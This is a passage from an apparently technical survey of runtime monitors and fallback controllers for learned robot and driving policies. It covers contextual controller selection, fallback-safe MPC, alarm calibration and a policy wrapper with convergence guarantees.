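$$\Pr(\text{violation}\mid c,\xi)=\sigma(\theta_c^{\top}\xi),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The vector $\theta_c$ contains the weight of each context feature. In operation, the monitor picks the controller with the lowest estimated probability. If none of them can be trusted, it switches to a fail-safe controller that performs worse but is known to be safe.

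For example, let rain intensity $x$ range from 0 to 1, and suppose the violation probability is $\sigma(-4+6x)$ for controller A and $\sigma(-2+x)$ for controller B. A is safer up to $x=0.4$, and B is safer in heavier rain. If the designer accepts a violation probability of at most 0.2, the monitor uses A up to 0.4, B from there to about 0.61, and the fail-safe above that.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues measure regret as the largest difference, over all contexts, between the chosen controller's violation probability and the best controller's. They bound this regret, assuming the formula above is correct. In two simulated driving scenarios, their monitors were safer and performed better than methods that ignore the context.

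They argue against the common practice of averaging the outputs of several controllers, because this dilutes each one's strengths. Averaging can do more harm with fallbacks. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and another steers right, their average drives straight into it.

With light level as the only feature, the formula can't describe a camera that fails in both darkness and glare, because the estimated risk can only rise or only fall as the light increases. The monitor also uses only the current context, so a driver's hidden temperament affects the monitor's choice only if some current measurement reveals it.

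A contextual bandit also does not model how one choice affects the next state, so it can learn which controller is safest in rain without learning whether that controller can take over at 20 m/s, 30 m from a junction.

### Planning so that the fallback stays possible

Training and detection make a hand-off more likely to succeed. Another approach is to stop the main policy from entering states where the fallback would no longer work.

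*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) does this for robots that rely on a neural network to interpret camera images. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action, and then plans again. If the network fails, the robot may be unable to determine its position, so the fallback has to work with the remaining sensors.

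Their method depends on a recovery set, a set of states where the robot can stay safe without the camera. For a delivery drone, this could be every state in which it has landed on open ground. At every step, the controller computes both a normal plan and a fallback plan that reaches the recovery set within $T+1$ steps. Let $\mathcal R_k$ contain every state the robot could be in after $k$ steps of the fallback plan, allowing for wind and for ordinary errors in its position estimate. The plans have to satisfy

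$$\mathcal R_k\subseteq\mathcal X\ \ (k=0,\dots,T),\qquad \mathcal R_{T+1}\subseteq\mathcal X_R,\qquad u_t=u_t^F$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of safe states and $\mathcal X_R$ is the recovery set. The last condition makes both plans start with the same action. If the camera fails one step later, the robot has already completed the first step of the fallback plan and can carry out the rest.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the robot never leaves the safe states if it has a valid pair of plans at the start and the monitor catches every perception fault when it occurs. The proof also assumes a known model of the robot's motion, known limits on disturbances, and backup sensors that are always accurate.

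In one simulation, a drone has to cross a busy road where it must not land. It keeps a landing site on the near side within reach, slows down, and crosses only after finding a plan that reaches the far side. A drone that looks for a landing site only after its camera fails comes down on the road.

#### Calibrating the alarm

The proof needs a reliable alarm. Sinha and colleagues start with any score that tends to rise when camera images look unusual. They run the robot in the new setting, record the score at the first fault of each run, and use these scores to set the alarm. With 99 recorded faults and $\delta=0.05$, the alarm goes off once the current score exceeds the fifth-lowest recorded one. In general, with $n$ recorded faults, the probability of missing a fault is at most

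$$\delta+\frac{1}{n+1}+\mathrm{TV}$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much conditions at the first fault differ between calibration and deployment. It is zero if both the conditions and the way the robot operates stay the same, and the limit in the example is then 6%. A useful alarm with a total risk of 5% needs at least 20 recorded faults, and one with a risk of 0.1% needs at least 1,000.

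They tested this on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its network was trained on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the tests included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. After 100 calibration runs, the system raised almost no false alarms in 900 test runs, even with the total risk set at 5%. With the risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway, and over 80% of the runs in which it stopped would otherwise have ended in failure.

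The remaining stops were unnecessary, because a bad position estimate doesn't always lead to an accident. The method also has no way to return to normal operation after an alarm. For fallbacks, the main weakness is the TV term, which nobody can calculate for kinds of change missing from the calibration runs. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the surprises a fallback is supposed to handle.

### Limiting repeated switching

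Two policies that are each safe when followed consistently can cause a crash if the agent alternates between them. On a normal day in the opening example, the oncoming car blocks the crossing point from 2.8 to 4 seconds. The main policy crosses before then, and the fallback crosses after. If the agent keeps switching so that each policy is in control half the time, the average acceleration is −1 m/s². The agent's car then reaches the crossing point after about 3.3 seconds and hits the oncoming car.

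The planner of Lecerf and colleagues chooses again at every step and has no rule to prevent frequent switching. A designer could require a minimum time between switches, or require the new policy to be clearly better before the agent switches, but both rules delay urgent switches.

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2025), in *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees*, limit how often the agent can use the main policy. Their wrapper uses the main policy's critic, the part of a learning agent that estimates the value $\hat v(s)$ of each state. It keeps a record $v^\dagger$, which starts at the value of the first state. At each step, the wrapper does the following:

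1. If $\hat v(s_t)\ge v^\dagger+\nu$, it uses the main policy and raises the record to $\hat v(s_t)$. The threshold $\nu$ is a small positive number.
2. Otherwise, it uses the main policy with probability $\rho_t$ and the fallback with probability $1-\rho_t$.

The probabilities $\rho_t$ have to shrink fast enough that their sum is finite. The designer can set $\rho_t=p\lambda^t$, where $p$ is the initial trust in the main policy and $\lambda<1$ determines how quickly that trust fades.

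Bolychev and colleagues prove that if the fallback eventually reaches the goal from every starting state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, then so does the wrapped policy. The proof requires the critic's values to have an upper limit $\bar v$. Each use of the main policy under rule 1 raises the record by at least $\nu$, so rule 1 can select the main policy at most $(\bar v-\hat v(s_0))/\nu$ times. Because the $\rho_t$ have a finite sum, rule 2 also selects it only finitely often. The agent therefore eventually uses only the fallback, which reaches the goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

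For example, if the critic's value starts at −10 and can't exceed 0, a threshold of 0.05 allows at most 200 uses under rule 1. With $p=1$ and $\lambda=0.99$, rule 2 adds at most 100 uses on average. Each use can cause at most two hand-offs, so the average number of hand-offs is at most about 600.

#### The extended version

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) extends the theory and tests it on more tasks. If the fallback reduces the average distance from the goal at a known rate, the paper can bound the probability that the agent gets close to the goal by a given time and, under further conditions, the probability that it stays there. The wrapper now normally uses only the fallback once the agent has reached the goal.

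The table shows average returns and, in brackets, the share of trials that ended at the goal. The Guarded setting gives the main policy a small part in the early steps, while Almost Open lets it act nearly all the time until the agent reaches the goal.

| Task | Main policy | Fallback | Guarded | Almost Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −341 (77%) | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | −306 (84%) |
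| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −625 (92%) | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −518 (99%) |
| Underwater vehicle | −539 (100%) | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −537 (100%) |
| Underwater vehicle, poorly trained main policy | −5,824 (5%) | −660 (100%) | −1,889 (100%) | −5,647 (10%) |

In the first three rows, the Guarded combination had a better average return than either policy alone, although the fallback chose about 84% of its actions. With a poorly trained main policy, the wrapper still reached the goal but did much worse than the fallback alone. An agent whose main policy has failed because of a change may be in a similar position, and would then do better to use only the fallback.

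Some trials in the Almost Open setting missed the goal despite the theorem, because the theorem only covers what happens eventually. If the main policy takes the agent far from the goal, the fallback may not have enough steps left in the episode to bring it back.

Malaniya and colleagues also compared the wrapper with single policies trained under a limit on how often they could miss the goal. Once well trained, these policies reached it in 99% to 100% of trials without switching. Guarded had a higher average return in all four tasks, but its advantage in reaching the goal was clear only earlier in training.

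The wrapper also tolerated large random errors in the critic's estimates. When the errors had a standard deviation of 200 times the threshold $\nu$, every trial still reached the goal, though returns fell noticeably in two of the four tasks. The experiment tested only random errors, but a change in the environment would probably cause consistent ones.

The theorem doesn't rule out collisions on the way to the goal, and Malaniya and colleagues say that their method does not detect or prevent them. The theorem also assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every state in the agent's actual environment. This may be reasonable for a pendulum, which can always swing up again, but at the junction the assumption fails as soon as the car is too close to the lorry to stop in time.
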